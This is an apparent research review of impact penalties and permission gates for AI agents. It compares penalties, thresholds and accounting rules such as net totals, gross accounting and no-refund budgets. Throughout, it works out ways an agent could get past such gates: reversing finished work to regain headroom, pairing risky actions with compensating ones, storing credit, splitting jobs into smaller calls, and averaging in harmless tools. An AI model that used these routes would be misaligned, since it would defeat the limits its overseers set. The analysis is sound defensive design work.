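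In principle, this handles both examples. The agent on the conveyor belt receives its reward when it rescues the vase, and the new baseline contains a safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would now add to the penalty. The agent going to the store receives no reward until it arrives, so the old baseline, with the door closed and the vase intact, still applies as it leaves, and it has a reason to close the door. The agent also earns nothing after finishing, so the repair doesn't give it a new reason to resist being switched off.

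The designer must still run rollouts at each restart. Otherwise, an agent that reached the store before the wind picked up would escape any penalty for the vase. The method also works only if rewards are rare and come only when the agent completes something. Designers often add small intermediate rewards, called shaping terms, to speed up learning. A point for stepping outside would restart the baseline with the door open, and the agent would no longer have a reason to close it.

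### Using causes to separate the two kinds

Lindner and colleagues suggest building the distinction into the baseline. The designer would start from a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and find the goal state in it. The agent could not interfere with the goal state's effects but could offset any others.

In the door example, one arrow runs from the open door to the broken vase and another from the open door to the agent's arrival at the store. Arriving doesn't cause the breakage, so the agent may prevent the breakage. In the conveyor belt example, the vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the rule protects its survival. The rule also seems to stop the AI in Arbital's cancer example from killing people to restore the old death rate, since the cure causes the lower rate.

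However, the rule would also protect harmful consequences. If the rescued vase ended up in a walkway, the agent could not move it out of people's way, because the vase is there as a result of the rescue. Someone must also supply the graph, which is easy for a door and a vase but much harder for a city or a company's computer network. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a distinct goal state as an open issue.

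### Proposals since 2021

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) instead model an agent that works towards an imperfect objective until its designer reveals the true one. They prove that the best policy balances the reward the agent expects before then against its ability to pursue a range of possible objectives afterwards. A broken vase reduces that ability, so on this account the agent has a reason both to close the door and to leave the rescued vase alone.

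But preserving options can lead an agent to interfere with other people. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping future tasks possible. Without a baseline, an agent that computed this reward exactly took the customer's sushi off the belt in every episode, because some future task might require it. With an inaction baseline, it left the sushi alone. So the designer still needs a baseline, and Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli write that choosing one "remains more of an art than a science". They tested an AUP agent on 1,000 random objectives in each of two gridworlds, revealing the objective at step 10. It beat an agent with no impact penalty on 78% of them in one world and 49% in the other, but they did not test offsetting in either world.

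Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, change the timing of the penalty. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give the amount the agent loses at each step as

$$\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards. If the agent starts at the baseline, the intermediate terms cancel when they are added up over $T$ steps:

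$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\, d_{t+1} - d_t\right) = \gamma^T d_T$$

*All's Well That Ends Well* proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. An agent that opens the door is penalized for the difference, and closing the door cancels that penalty, apart from a small effect of discounting. The stepwise baseline doesn't provide this incentive. But with an inaction baseline, an agent can cancel its penalty in the same way by putting the rescued vase back. Experiments by Griffin and colleagues in a range of gridworlds showed that the penalty can prevent side effects without stopping the agent from completing its task, but the formula doesn't distinguish closing the door from putting the vase back.

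Naiff and Goel suggest limiting offsetting by time. The agent would choose a plan for the next several steps, and the designer would compare the plan's results with those of inaction from the start of that window. The agent would have a reason to close a door it had just opened but none to reverse a change from long ago. Reversing an old change could harm people who have since made decisions that rely on it. But how recent an effect is doesn't show whether it belongs to the task. An agent could rescue a vase and put it back in danger within one window, and it would incur no penalty for damage that appeared after the window closed. Naiff and Goel consider some unwanted offsetting over short periods tolerable.

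### What the measure has to know

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued from the red-light example that an impact measure needs information about what things mean to people, because a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo any delayed effect, and that the two differ in size under the deviation measure, since a death removes more options. But she agreed that impact measures probably need some information of this kind, and thought agents might learn part of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

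The size of an effect doesn't determine when the agent should offset it, though. Breaking the vase in the house destroys the same kind of object and removes the same options as breaking the vase from the belt. The agent should close the door to prevent the first breakage, but it should not cause the second by undoing its rescue. To encourage both behaviors, the measure needs information about which effects belong to the task, and that information has to come from the reward, a causal graph or some other description of the task's purpose.

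## What changes when the limit is a threshold outside the agent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) mentions two ways to restrain an agent's impact: giving it a preference for reaching its goals with few side effects, or giving it a limited "budget" of impact. Research on offsetting adopted the first, as a penalty on every unit of impact. A permission gate with a threshold is closer to a budget, which creates fewer situations than a penalty in which the agent gains by undoing its work.

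Let $J(\pi)$ be the task reward an agent can expect from policy $\pi$, and $D(\pi)$ its measured impact. Under a penalty, the agent solves

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \beta D(\pi)$$

and under a threshold $L$ it solves

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le L$$

Researchers call a problem with such a limit a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

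In the vase example, impact can be measured as the number of steps on which the vase's condition differs from what it would have been without the agent. Keeping the vase safe then has an impact of 18, and putting it back on the belt has an impact of 2.

| Plan | Impact | Score with a penalty of 1 per unit | Score with a limit of 20 | Score with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue and keep | 18 | 32 | 50 | not allowed |
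| Rescue and return | 2 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 20, the agent earns 50 points whether it keeps the vase or returns it, so it would keep the vase if returning it took any effort. With a limit of 10, the only plan that stays within the limit and earns points is the one that destroys the vase, so the agent behaves as it does under the penalty. This comparison is derived from the two formulas using invented numbers, as are the worked examples below unless they name a source.

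A loose limit also removes the agent's incentive to do the offsetting a designer wants. In the store example, the broken vase counted as a deviation of 4, and closing the door took 1 point of effort. An agent with a limit of 10 and nothing else to do would leave the door open.

### The shadow price of impact

Let $V(L)$ be the highest reward the agent can earn while its impact stays at or below $L$. The shadow price is the slope of this function:

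$$\lambda(L) = \frac{dV}{dL}$$

The shadow price of the limit is the reward the agent would gain from one more unit of allowed impact. $V$, the most reward the agent can get within the limit, never falls as the limit rises, because every plan that fitted the old limit also fits the new one. Once the limit is high enough for the plan the agent would have chosen anyway, it no longer binds, so $V$ stops rising and the shadow price is zero. Under a penalty, by contrast, the agent gains $\beta$ for every unit of impact it removes, however little impact it has caused.

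*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measures a shadow price in a different setting, where an algorithm chooses among controllers for a physical system and has to keep the average overshoot within a budget. When the algorithm ignored the budget, it overshot by about 2 cm, so any larger budget made no difference. Tightening the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the shadow price from 0.11 to 6.04.

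Language-model agents show a similar pattern when the limit is on the number of steps they take. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents on coding tasks and told them at every turn how much of their budget remained. Three of the reward schemes did not penalize steps within the budget. Agents trained with these schemes made about 1.9 calls to other software per step when the budget was 10 steps, and 1.5 to 1.6 when it was 32. Agents trained only to complete the task made about one call per step at every budget.

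So the agents economised more when the limit was tighter, even though unused steps earned them nothing. They still economised somewhat at 32 steps, perhaps because that limit was tight for the hardest tasks or because a habit learned on small budgets carried over to large ones. If such habits are common, agents may economise more within a limit than the shadow price predicts. An agent can't recover a step by undoing it, so the experiment has no equivalent of offsetting.

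### When a fixed penalty is equivalent to a threshold

Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight on an impact penalty can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price. If the designer sets $\beta$ equal to $\lambda(L)$, the penalised problem should have the same solution as the problem with the limit.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove a version of this. Their limit applies to the expected total over time, rewards must be bounded, the agent may choose actions at random, and at least one policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare. Under these conditions, the best reward within the limit is

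$$V(L) = \min_{\beta \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[J(\pi) - \beta\,(D(\pi) - L)\big]$$

The proof relies on mixing policies. For any two policies, there is another whose long-run frequencies of states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, so its reward and impact are averages too. $V$ is therefore concave, and varying the penalty weight gives the same trade-off between reward and impact as varying the limit.

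The two problems can still lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent can do a job with an impact of 5, a job with an impact of 9, or both, and earns 50 points for each. The limit is an average impact of 10 per run. The best policy is to do both jobs on five runs out of nine and only the smaller job on the others, which meets the limit exactly and earns about 78 points per run on average. If $\beta$ is a little below 5.56, a penalised agent does both jobs every time and exceeds the limit. If $\beta$ is a little above 5.56, it does only the smaller job. At about 5.56 the two plans score equally, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to mix them in the right proportion.

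*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a case in which the penalised problem is even less informative. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two outer regions and as much of the rest as possible in a central region, which it has to cross to move between them. The designer gives each outer region a weight, and time in the centre has a weight of 1. If both outer weights are below 1, the agent never spends enough time in both outer regions. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same. No fixed pair of weights singles out the right policy, even though the theorem holds. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) also notes that a designer who knows the correct weight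 may still struggle to recover the best policy from it.

The theorem can fail when the designer is unsure how the world works and wants the limit to hold under every plausible model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the best reward within the limit may then differ from the value found by adjusting penalties.

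Naiff and Goel describe the cautious way to tune a penalty by hand, which is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent completes its task. This works only if behaviour changes gradually, and Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may jump from inaction straight to unsafe behaviour. In the example of the two jobs, the average impact jumps from 5 to 14 however finely the designer adjusts the weight. A threshold avoids this problem because the designer can set it at 10 without knowing what the jobs are worth to the agent.

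A gate that enforces the limit on every run is stricter than the limit in the theorem. It would never let the agent do both jobs, which together cause 14 units of impact, so the agent could earn only 50. A differently shaped penalty can imitate such a gate. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Jiang and colleagues that applies no penalty until the accumulated cost passes the threshold, then penalizes the whole accumulated cost at once. According to *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), a large enough penalty of this kind keeps the expected cost within the limit, and an infinite one rules out every run that would exceed it. An agent facing such a penalty gains nothing by reducing its impact while it is safely under the limit. The incentive to reduce impact therefore depends less on whether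 the limit is inside or outside the agent's reward than on whether impact below the limit lowers that reward.

### Undoing finished work to regain headroom

Suppose the gate's limit is 10 and the agent has finished a job with an impact of 9. It has 1 unit of headroom left, and its next job needs 5, so the gate blocks it. If the agent reverses the first job and the gate restores the 9 units, the agent has 10 units of headroom and the next job can go through. Each job earns 50 points, and reversing the first takes 2 points' worth of effort. The agent finishes with 98 points if it reverses the first job and 50 if it doesn't.

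As in the vase result, the agent completes a task, collects the reward and then destroys what it achieved. But an agent that loses $\beta$ for each unit of final impact would reverse the first job whenever $9\beta$ is more than 2, even if it had nothing left to do. Under the gate, the agent reverses the job only if another one is waiting and doesn't fit. If the next job needed 1 unit instead of 5, the agent would leave the first job in place. If it could reverse part of the first job, it would recover the 4 units it needs and have no reason to undo more.

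Krakovna's remedy for the vase, a reward that depends on the task staying done, is harder to apply here. Suppose the agent loses its original 50 points if it reverses the first job. It would finish with 48 points by reversing the job and 50 by leaving it, so it leaves it. But if the next job were worth 60 points, reversing the first job would bring the total to 58, and the agent would reverse it. In the vase example, the designer only had to make the lasting reward larger than a penalty the designer had chosen, whereas under a gate the loss has to exceed the value of the next job, which the designer may not know in advance.

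The example also depends on the refund, and not every accounting rule gives one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a gate that gives none. Before each action with outside consequences, the gate makes a cautious estimate of how much risk the action adds compared with a safe default, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. It subtracts this estimate from a fixed budget. If the remaining budget is too small, the gate blocks the action, replaces it with the safe default or asks a person. An action that reduces risk uses none of the budget but adds nothing back, so an agent could not regain budget by reversing a finished job.

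### Pairing a risky action with a compensating one

Now suppose an agent wants to delete an old database table. The deletion earns 50 points, and the gate scores its risk at 12, above the limit of 10. Backing up the table first takes effort worth 3 points and lowers the deletion's risk score to 4. The agent earns nothing if it attempts the deletion alone, and 47 points if it backs up the table first.

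In the vase experiments, the agent offset the rescue after it had already collected its reward, and offsetting did not make any further action possible. Here the agent takes the compensating action before the deletion, and only because the gate would otherwise block the deletion. The compensating action does not undo anything.

A penalty can also lead an agent to make backups, but under different conditions. With a penalty of 1 point per unit of risk, the agent earns 38 points by deleting the table without a backup and 43 with one. Suppose deleting a smaller table has a risk score of 9 without a backup and 3 with one. The penalised agent still prefers to make the backup, because it earns 44 points with one and 41 without. Under the gate, the smaller deletion passes without a backup, so the agent skips it to save effort. For the larger deletion, the gated agent would also settle for any precaution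 that took less effort than a backup and lowered the risk score from 12 to just under 10.

The difference is greater when the compensating action has nothing to do with the risky one. Suppose the agent has used 6 units and wants to deploy a program that adds 6 more. It could also remove a public link it created earlier, which would lower the total by 3 and take effort worth 2 points. Under an additive penalty, the agent removes the link if $3\beta$ is more than 2, whether or not it deploys the program. Under a gate with a limit of 10 that gives credit for the removal, the agent has no reason to remove the link until it wants to deploy the program, which would take the total to 12.

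Chen's rule against refunds would prevent the trade between the link and the deployment, but it might not prevent the backup. Chen calculates each charge from the agent's history up to that point, so a deletion after a backup could receive a lower charge than one without a backup. This inference from Chen's definitions would hold only if the gate's estimate took the backup into account.

### Storing credit for later

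An agent may also lower its measured impact before it has a particular risky action to take. Suppose it has used 6 of its 10 units and has a 30% chance of receiving a job tomorrow that needs 8 units and earns 50 points. Some clean-up today would lower the total by 5 and take effort worth 1 point. The job would then bring the total to 9 instead of 14, so it would fit within the limit. Cleaning up today is worth $0.3 \times 50 - 1 = 14$ points on average, although the limit isn't binding yet.

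But the agent could wait and clean up only if the job arrives, which is worth $0.3 \times (50 - 1) = 14.7$ points. Storing credit is better only if the chance to clean up might disappear, and in this example a probability of about 5% is enough. An agent would therefore store credit mainly when jobs arrive with tight deadlines or when easy ways to reduce impact don't last. The claim that an agent with headroom gains nothing by undoing its work holds only if the headroom covers what the agent expects to do later as well as what it is doing now.

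Storing credit doesn't arise in the vase result, because a penalised agent gains from reducing its impact as soon as it does so. What the agent can store under a gate depends on what the gate measures. If the gate measures distance from a baseline, an agent that has caused no impact has nothing to reduce. If it measures the overall risk of a computer system, the agent might earn credit by fixing faults it didn't cause.

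Constrained learning has a similar problem. The usual measure of how well an algorithm keeps to its limit adds up violations over many episodes and subtracts any margin by which it stayed under. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls the result "error cancellations", since an algorithm can break the limit in one episode and make up for it in another. A drone that leaves its permitted track does not repair the damage by flying too cautiously next time. Lamb and colleagues raise the concern that agents trained on budgets of several sizes could overspend on tight budgets and compensate on generous ones if the limit applied only to the average. They therefore set a separate limit for each budget in the schemes that learned how heavily to penalize overspending.

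The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues limits how much credit an agent can store. While the agent acts, the method raises the weight on each requirement the agent falls short of and lowers the weight on each one it exceeds. The weight can't go below zero, so once it reaches zero, the agent earns no further credit for exceeding that requirement.

### Gates that create no such incentive

All three derivations assume that the agent responds to the gate, but a gate doesn't have to be part of the agent's reward. In the headroom example, the gate affects the reward indirectly, because the agent loses 50 points if it can't do the next job. If the designer added the gate after training, training can't have rewarded the agent for getting past it. A capable agent might still work out from a refusal how to get past the gate.

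Even an agent that trains with a gate may not adapt to it. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor can override. It proves that Q-learning, the method used in the vase experiments, learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward do take the overrides into account, and can favour policies that lead to states where the supervisor constrains the agent less. Restoring headroom would be one way to reach such states. The result for Q-learning assumes that the algorithm learns from the action actually carried out. If the software instead records a refused call as an action that achieved nothing, the refusal becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning could learn to avoid it too.

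A gate may also score each call separately and keep no running total. Finished work then uses up no headroom, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it or by storing credit. The agent can still pair actions if both are in the same call, such as a script that makes a backup and then deletes a table, or if the gate takes account of an existing backup when it scores the deletion. But it may be easier for the agent to divide a job with an impact of 14 into two calls of 7, each of which would pass a limit of 10. Chen proves that the total charge based on cumulative exposure is the same however the agent divides its actions, provided the gate counts them all together and exposure captures everything relevant to the risk.

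Finally, the agent may lose little or nothing from a refusal. If another route to the same reward has a low impact, the shadow price is zero and the agent can take that route. If there is no safer route and the agent earns nothing for the job, it has no reason to compensate and can stop. If the gate escalates to a person, the agent might do better to ask. In the headroom example, reversing the first job gains 48 points, so asking is better if it takes no effort and the person approves more than 96% of such requests.

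A designer can also penalize an agent for exceeding a limit, in addition to withholding the reward. Lamb and colleagues compared a scheme that gave agents nothing when they went over budget with one that gave them −1. The −1 scheme generally led to the most runs within budget, but its success rate was on average 6.0 percentage points below that of the best scheme at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for the zero-reward scheme. They suggest that the agents became hesitant near the limit. If refusals at an impact gate had the same effect, some agents would give up a risky job that they could have made acceptable with a compensating action.

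## How a gate adds up impact decides whether compensation pays

A compensating action can get a risky one through a gate only if the gate's calculation includes the compensation. For example, an agent might face a gate with an impact limit of 10 and have two possible actions. Action A earns the agent 50 points and has a measured impact of +14. Action B earns nothing, requires effort worth 3 points, and has a measured impact of −8. These numbers are invented, as are those in later worked examples that name no source.

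### One pair of actions under five rules

A single-call check compares each action's score with the limit and keeps no running total. It refuses A because A's score of 14 is over the limit of 10. It allows B, but B doesn't change A's score, so the agent has no reason to take B.

Another kind of gate evaluates a whole plan and compares its net impact at the end with the limit. A and B have a net impact of 14 − 8 = 6, so the gate allows the plan in either order and the agent earns 47 points. If the plan starts with A, the impact is 14 until the agent takes B, and it stays at 14 if B fails or the agent stops early. The gate therefore has to make sure that the agent finishes the plan.

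A gate that keeps a running net total applies the limit before every action. From a total of zero, A would bring the total to 14, so the gate refuses it. If the agent takes B first, the total falls to −8, and A then passes at 6. An agent that tried A first could take B after the refusal and try A again, so choosing the wrong order results in one failed attempt. This rule puts no limit on the size of a single action. If an agent could take B five times, the total would fall to −40, and an action measuring 45 would then pass at 5.

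If the total cannot fall below zero, the agent cannot store this credit. Taking B first leaves the total at 0, and A would then raise it to 14, so the gate refuses A in either order. No action larger than the limit can pass, because the total before it is never below zero. But B can still make room for a later action. Suppose the agent has used 6 units and wants to do a job that measures 7. The gate refuses the job because it would raise the total to 13. If the agent takes B first, the total falls from 6 to 0, and the gate allows the job because it raises the total only to 7.

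A gate that uses gross accounting adds 14 for A and nothing for B. It refuses A in both orders, and it refuses the job too, because B doesn't reduce the 6 units already used.

| Rule | A, then B | B, then A | 6 units used, then B, then a job of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call check | refuses A | refuses A | allows the job, with or without B |
| Net total at the end of the plan | allows both, at 6 | allows both, at 6 | allows the job, at 5 |
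| Running net total | refuses A | allows both, at 6 | allows the job, at 5 |
| Running total with a floor at zero | refuses A | refuses A, at 14 | allows the job, at 7 |
| Gross accounting | refuses A | refuses A | refuses the job, at 13 |

The rules also differ when an agent makes a change and reverses it many times. A change of plus 7 followed by minus 7 returns a net total to where it started, with or without the floor, so the agent may repeat the pair indefinitely. Gross accounting allows the pair only once, because a second plus 7 would bring the total to 14, over the limit. In the earlier example of an agent that keeps restarting a service, each restart stops the service and starts it again, so a net total could be zero after five hundred restarts.

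### When B changes the price of A

A gate can also let B affect the measurement of A. Suppose A deletes a database table and B backs it up. Without a backup, the deletion measures 14 because the data would be permanently lost. With one, it measures 6 for the disruption until somebody restores the data. If the agent makes the backup first, the gate scores B at 0 and A at 6, and A passes every rule in the table, including gross accounting.

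The 6 is the same number that net accounting gave. But net accounting lets an agent apply the backup's credit to any action, whereas remeasuring lowers the impact only of actions that the backup makes safer. Suppose a payment to a supplier also measures 14. Under a running net total, the credit of 8 brings the total to 6 and the gate allows the payment, even though a backup doesn't make a payment any safer. A gate that remeasures actions still measures the payment at 14 and refuses it.

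The credit from a backup can be used up, while the backup itself may keep protecting against later deletions. After the backup and the first deletion, the net total is 6, so a second deletion measuring 14 would raise it to 20. If the gate instead lowers the measured impact of each deletion that a backup protects against, a backup covering both tables reduces each deletion to 6. Both deletions would then pass a single-call check, but a gate that uses a running total would block the second because the total would reach 12.

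Repricing A requires more information than giving credit for B. Credit requires only one number for B, while repricing requires an estimate of how the result of A depends on B, and confirmation that the backup exists and covers the right table. If the agent deletes the backup after deleting the table, the second deletion should measure about 8, because nobody could then restore the data. A gate that treated the backup as an ordinary old file would score that deletion too low.

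### Charging for added risk and refunding nothing

Chen combines gross accounting with some room for repricing. For an action $a$ with safe default $a^0$, the charge is

$$c_t^+(a) = \max\big\{\rho_t(L^{a}) - \rho_t(L^{a^0}),\ 0\big\}$$

$L^a$ is the final loss if the agent takes the action and then follows a fixed plan, and $L^{a^0}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default and then follows the same plan. The function $\rho_t$ turns an uncertain loss into a single number at the time of the decision. The contract specifies the safe default in advance. For paying an invoice, the default is to draft a payment for approval, and for deleting a table, it is to log the proposal. If the default weren't fixed in advance, an operator could pick a risky one to make the action look less risky by comparison.

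Because of the maximum, B's charge would be 0 rather than −8, and A's would be 14 unless the estimate took the backup into account. If the fixed plan includes cleaning up after A, it also lowers A's charge before any clean-up has happened. An agent that then departed from the plan would have received the lower charge without doing the clean-up. This follows from the definition, and a designer could avoid it by choosing a plan with no clean-up.

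Chen's no-splitting theorem concerns an underwriting boundary, which is a set of actions that the gate counts together, such as one company's payments in one currency over a rolling period. Let $E_t$ be the cumulative exposure inside the boundary before step $t$, and let $\Phi$ be a function that turns exposure into a total charge. Each action costs the increase in $\Phi$ that it causes, so over $T$ actions the agent pays

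$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(E_{t+1}) - \Phi(E_t)\big] = \Phi(E_T) - \Phi(E_0)$$

Every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. Suppose $\Phi(E) = E^2/10$. One action that raises exposure from 0 to 10 counts as 10. Two actions that raise it by 5 each count as 2.5 and 7.5, which also add up to 10, so the agent gains nothing by dividing the work.

If exposure could fall, the same cancellation would bring the total for a matched pair to zero. For example, if another action brought exposure from 10 back to 0, it would add 0 − 10 = −10, and the whole sequence would total zero. The agent could then repeat the sequence without limit, as it could under net accounting. Chen excludes this case by defining every action's contribution to exposure as zero or more.

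Charging only for increases would not preserve the theorem. If exposure could fall and $\Phi$ equalled exposure, the charge for A and B as separate calls would be 14, since B would earn no refund. A single script that did both would raise exposure by 6, so the charge would be 6. Agents would then gain by combining calls, whereas the theorem dealt with splitting them. A companion paper, *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), states the theorem for charges that are never negative. With that restriction, the equation holds only if no action lowers $\Phi$.

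The theorem also assumes that the risk of loss depends on earlier actions inside the boundary only through the exposure they added. Backups are a problem for this assumption because a backup makes deleted data recoverable only if it came before the deletion. The gate would therefore have to record the backup as well as the exposure. Chen warns that where the assumption fails, an agent may be able to lower its total charge by choosing the order of its actions. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent moving part of a job to another session, company or proxy agent outside the boundary.

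Chen (2026) builds such a gate in *Insuring Every Action*. It sorts actions into seven classes and charges nothing for three of them: reading, adding new data, and payments or refunds below a fixed cap. A backup that only adds data would therefore carry no charge, but it would earn no budget either. For changes to existing data, the class depends on whether the system can recover the old value. The exemption for small sums may leave a gap, because the no-splitting theorem covers only actions that carry a charge. An agent could avoid the charge on a large refund by splitting it into several below the cap, unless the operator also limited the total of small refunds.

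Chen ran the gate on database changes, customer refunds and recorded agent runs from the retail and airline parts of τ-bench, a public test of agents that use tools. The budget at which the gate released half of the consequential actions ranged from 289 to 6,457 units across the four settings. In a live test on a real database, three language models worked under the same rules, and the gate prevented all losses at a low budget. The models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a first refusal. Chen reports how much the gate released and how long the models persisted, but these measures don't show whether any model looked for a compensating action.

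### Charging the loss left after recovery

The irreversibility budget of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler counts only the loss that would remain after recovery. Suppose A is an order worth 14 and the company can count on recovering 8 by cancelling it. The gate counts 6 against the budget, so it allows the order before anyone has cancelled anything. With the table and the backup, the safeguard existed before the risky action, but here the gate subtracts the 8 for a cancellation that may never happen.

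The ledger reserves the charge before the order goes out, confirms it when the order is final, and refunds it after cancellation or successful compensation. A refund returns all or part of an earlier charge, so it can't push the balance below zero. An agent with no charges would therefore gain nothing from B, just as it would under a running total with a floor. But an agent could regain headroom by cancelling a finished order, which is the kind of offsetting in the earlier example of two jobs.

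The ledger should refund only the recovery that the charge didn't already assume. The charge of 6 units for the order worth 14 assumes that the company will recover 8. If the company recovers 10, the actual loss is 4, so the ledger should return 2 units. Crediting the full 10 would count the expected 8 twice.

The simulation ran fifty purchasing agents for 1,000 time steps. Each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order in an ordinary step, and the chance rose to 5% during a burst of 50 steps. This gives about 24 proposals in ordinary steps and 125 in the burst. The median order was worth about $15,000. On average the company recovered 75% of an order's value and lost 25%, but the ledger charged 52%, a level the loss would exceed only one time in twenty.

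Under the budget, actual exposure averaged about 0.48 times the company's tolerance, because the average loss was a little under half the charge. It stayed near that level as the fleet grew. With checks on individual calls, ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but exposure reached 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand. However, the budget limited useful work. It allowed all the routine orders before the burst but only 14% of the orders in the burst, and later orders had to wait until the budget was replenished.

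When colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders, the call-by-call checks let all of it through, while the ledger let through $459,000 however finely they split it. Because the ledger charged orders by remaining loss, it also distinguished those the company could cancel from final ones. On a mixture of the two, it let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the orders' full price.

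These results depend on the estimates of recovery. Halving the charges pushed exposure over the tolerance in 32% of runs. Wrongly declaring colluding agents' transfers refundable let about $1.0 million through and pushed 77% of runs over the tolerance. The design tries to prevent such mistakes by having a trusted registry, never the agent, decide whether an order is refundable. The registry puts anything it can't identify in the matching class with the highest charge. But if it wrongly labels an order refundable, the agent gets a lower charge for compensation that nobody can carry out.

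Correct labels did not reliably keep exposure within the tolerance when recoveries failed together. In another test, the event that triggered the burst also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the ledger detected the change almost at once. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance.

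Mohammadi and Bindschaedler did not test refunds. They acknowledge that this makes the budget look more restrictive than it might be in practice, and they list refund manipulation as a threat. Their simulation is therefore good evidence about counting exposure across a fleet, but no evidence about whether agents would cancel useful orders to regain budget.

### Totals that only rise

RATION, the framework by Du and colleagues, keeps a separate total for each quantity it limits. An agent can't trade unused emails for extra transfers, and there is no overall score for B to reduce. The monitor adds a call to the totals only after it runs, so blocked and held calls add nothing. It has no rule for deducting from a total, so if a user limits an agent to $200 of transfers in total and the agent sends $150, it has $50 left even if the recipient returns the money.

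This is gross accounting, with the added disadvantage that compensation itself uses headroom, since making a backup is a write call. Suppose an agent may make ten write calls and has made nine. If it uses the tenth for a backup, it has none left for the deletion that the backup was supposed to make safe. Clean-up that a designer would welcome, such as removing a temporary file, also uses headroom.

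An agent can get past some of these limits by proposing the same action again, without compensating. When the monitor holds a call at a threshold calibrated on past runs, the agent gets a message to propose the action again if the task needs it. Each hold raises the threshold by half, so a threshold of 10 reaches about 34 after three holds. Limits that come from the user's request don't rise, and the monitor blocks any call that would exceed them. Du and colleagues designed this procedure for tests without a person present, and suggest that a deployed system ask the user instead.

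They also measured how much each kind of limit helped against attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. On the AgentDyn benchmark, 53.7% of attacks succeeded without any defence. Limits on individual calls, taken from the user's request, reduced this to 22.4%, and adding the user's limits on totals reduced it to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools then brought it to 5.9%, and the calibrated thresholds brought it to 1.4%. The thresholds also lowered the share of user tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecom tasks of DTap, the calibrated thresholds did not change the attack success rate, which was already down to 6.4%. So totals that can't fall clearly helped on one benchmark, but much of the protection on both came from limits on individual calls.

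*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that also gives agents another attempt after a refusal. At each step, the system estimates how high the safety cost could go in bad cases and compares the estimate with the remaining budget. If the estimate is higher, the system asks for a different action and checks again. If the two are equal, it allows the step and then ends the task. A compensating action would help here if it lowered the estimate for the next step, which again amounts to repricing.

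### The highest score and the weighted sum

A gate may also have to combine several risks in one request. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* suggests taking either the highest risk among the tools involved or a weighted sum. In its example, an agent responding to a security breach asks to change a firewall rule, rated 9.5 out of 10, and restore a database from a backup, rated 7.0. The higher rating exceeds the threshold of 8.0, so the request goes to a person.

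Adding an action to a request can never lower the request's maximum rating. Restoring the database may well reduce the damage from the breach, but the score stays at 9.5 as long as the request includes the firewall change. Each tool's rating is fixed regardless of what the agent has already done, so earlier actions wouldn't lower the firewall change's rating either. The rule therefore gives the agent no incentive to pair a risky action with one that offsets it, but it also gives no credit for a real safeguard. The paper contains no experiments.

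By contrast, a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on each tool would score the firewall change alone at 4.75 and let it pass, although its rating of 9.5 is far above the threshold. If the designer instead rescales the weights to add up to 1, the sum becomes an average, and an agent can lower it by adding harmless tools. A request that combined the firewall change with reading an unrelated list of sales leads, which the paper rates at 3.0, would average 6.25 and pass.

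*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found a similar dilution in an experiment on individual fields of tool calls. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the researchers allowed an overall error rate of 10%. Controlling the overall rate kept errors to 2.9% of all fields but let through every field that attackers had targeted. When the researchers set a limit for each type of field, none of the targeted fields got through.

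Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, examines the weighted sum more closely. The gate measures several danger signals $m_i$, multiplies each by a positive weight $w_i$, and allows the action if

$$\sum_i w_i m_i < \tau$$

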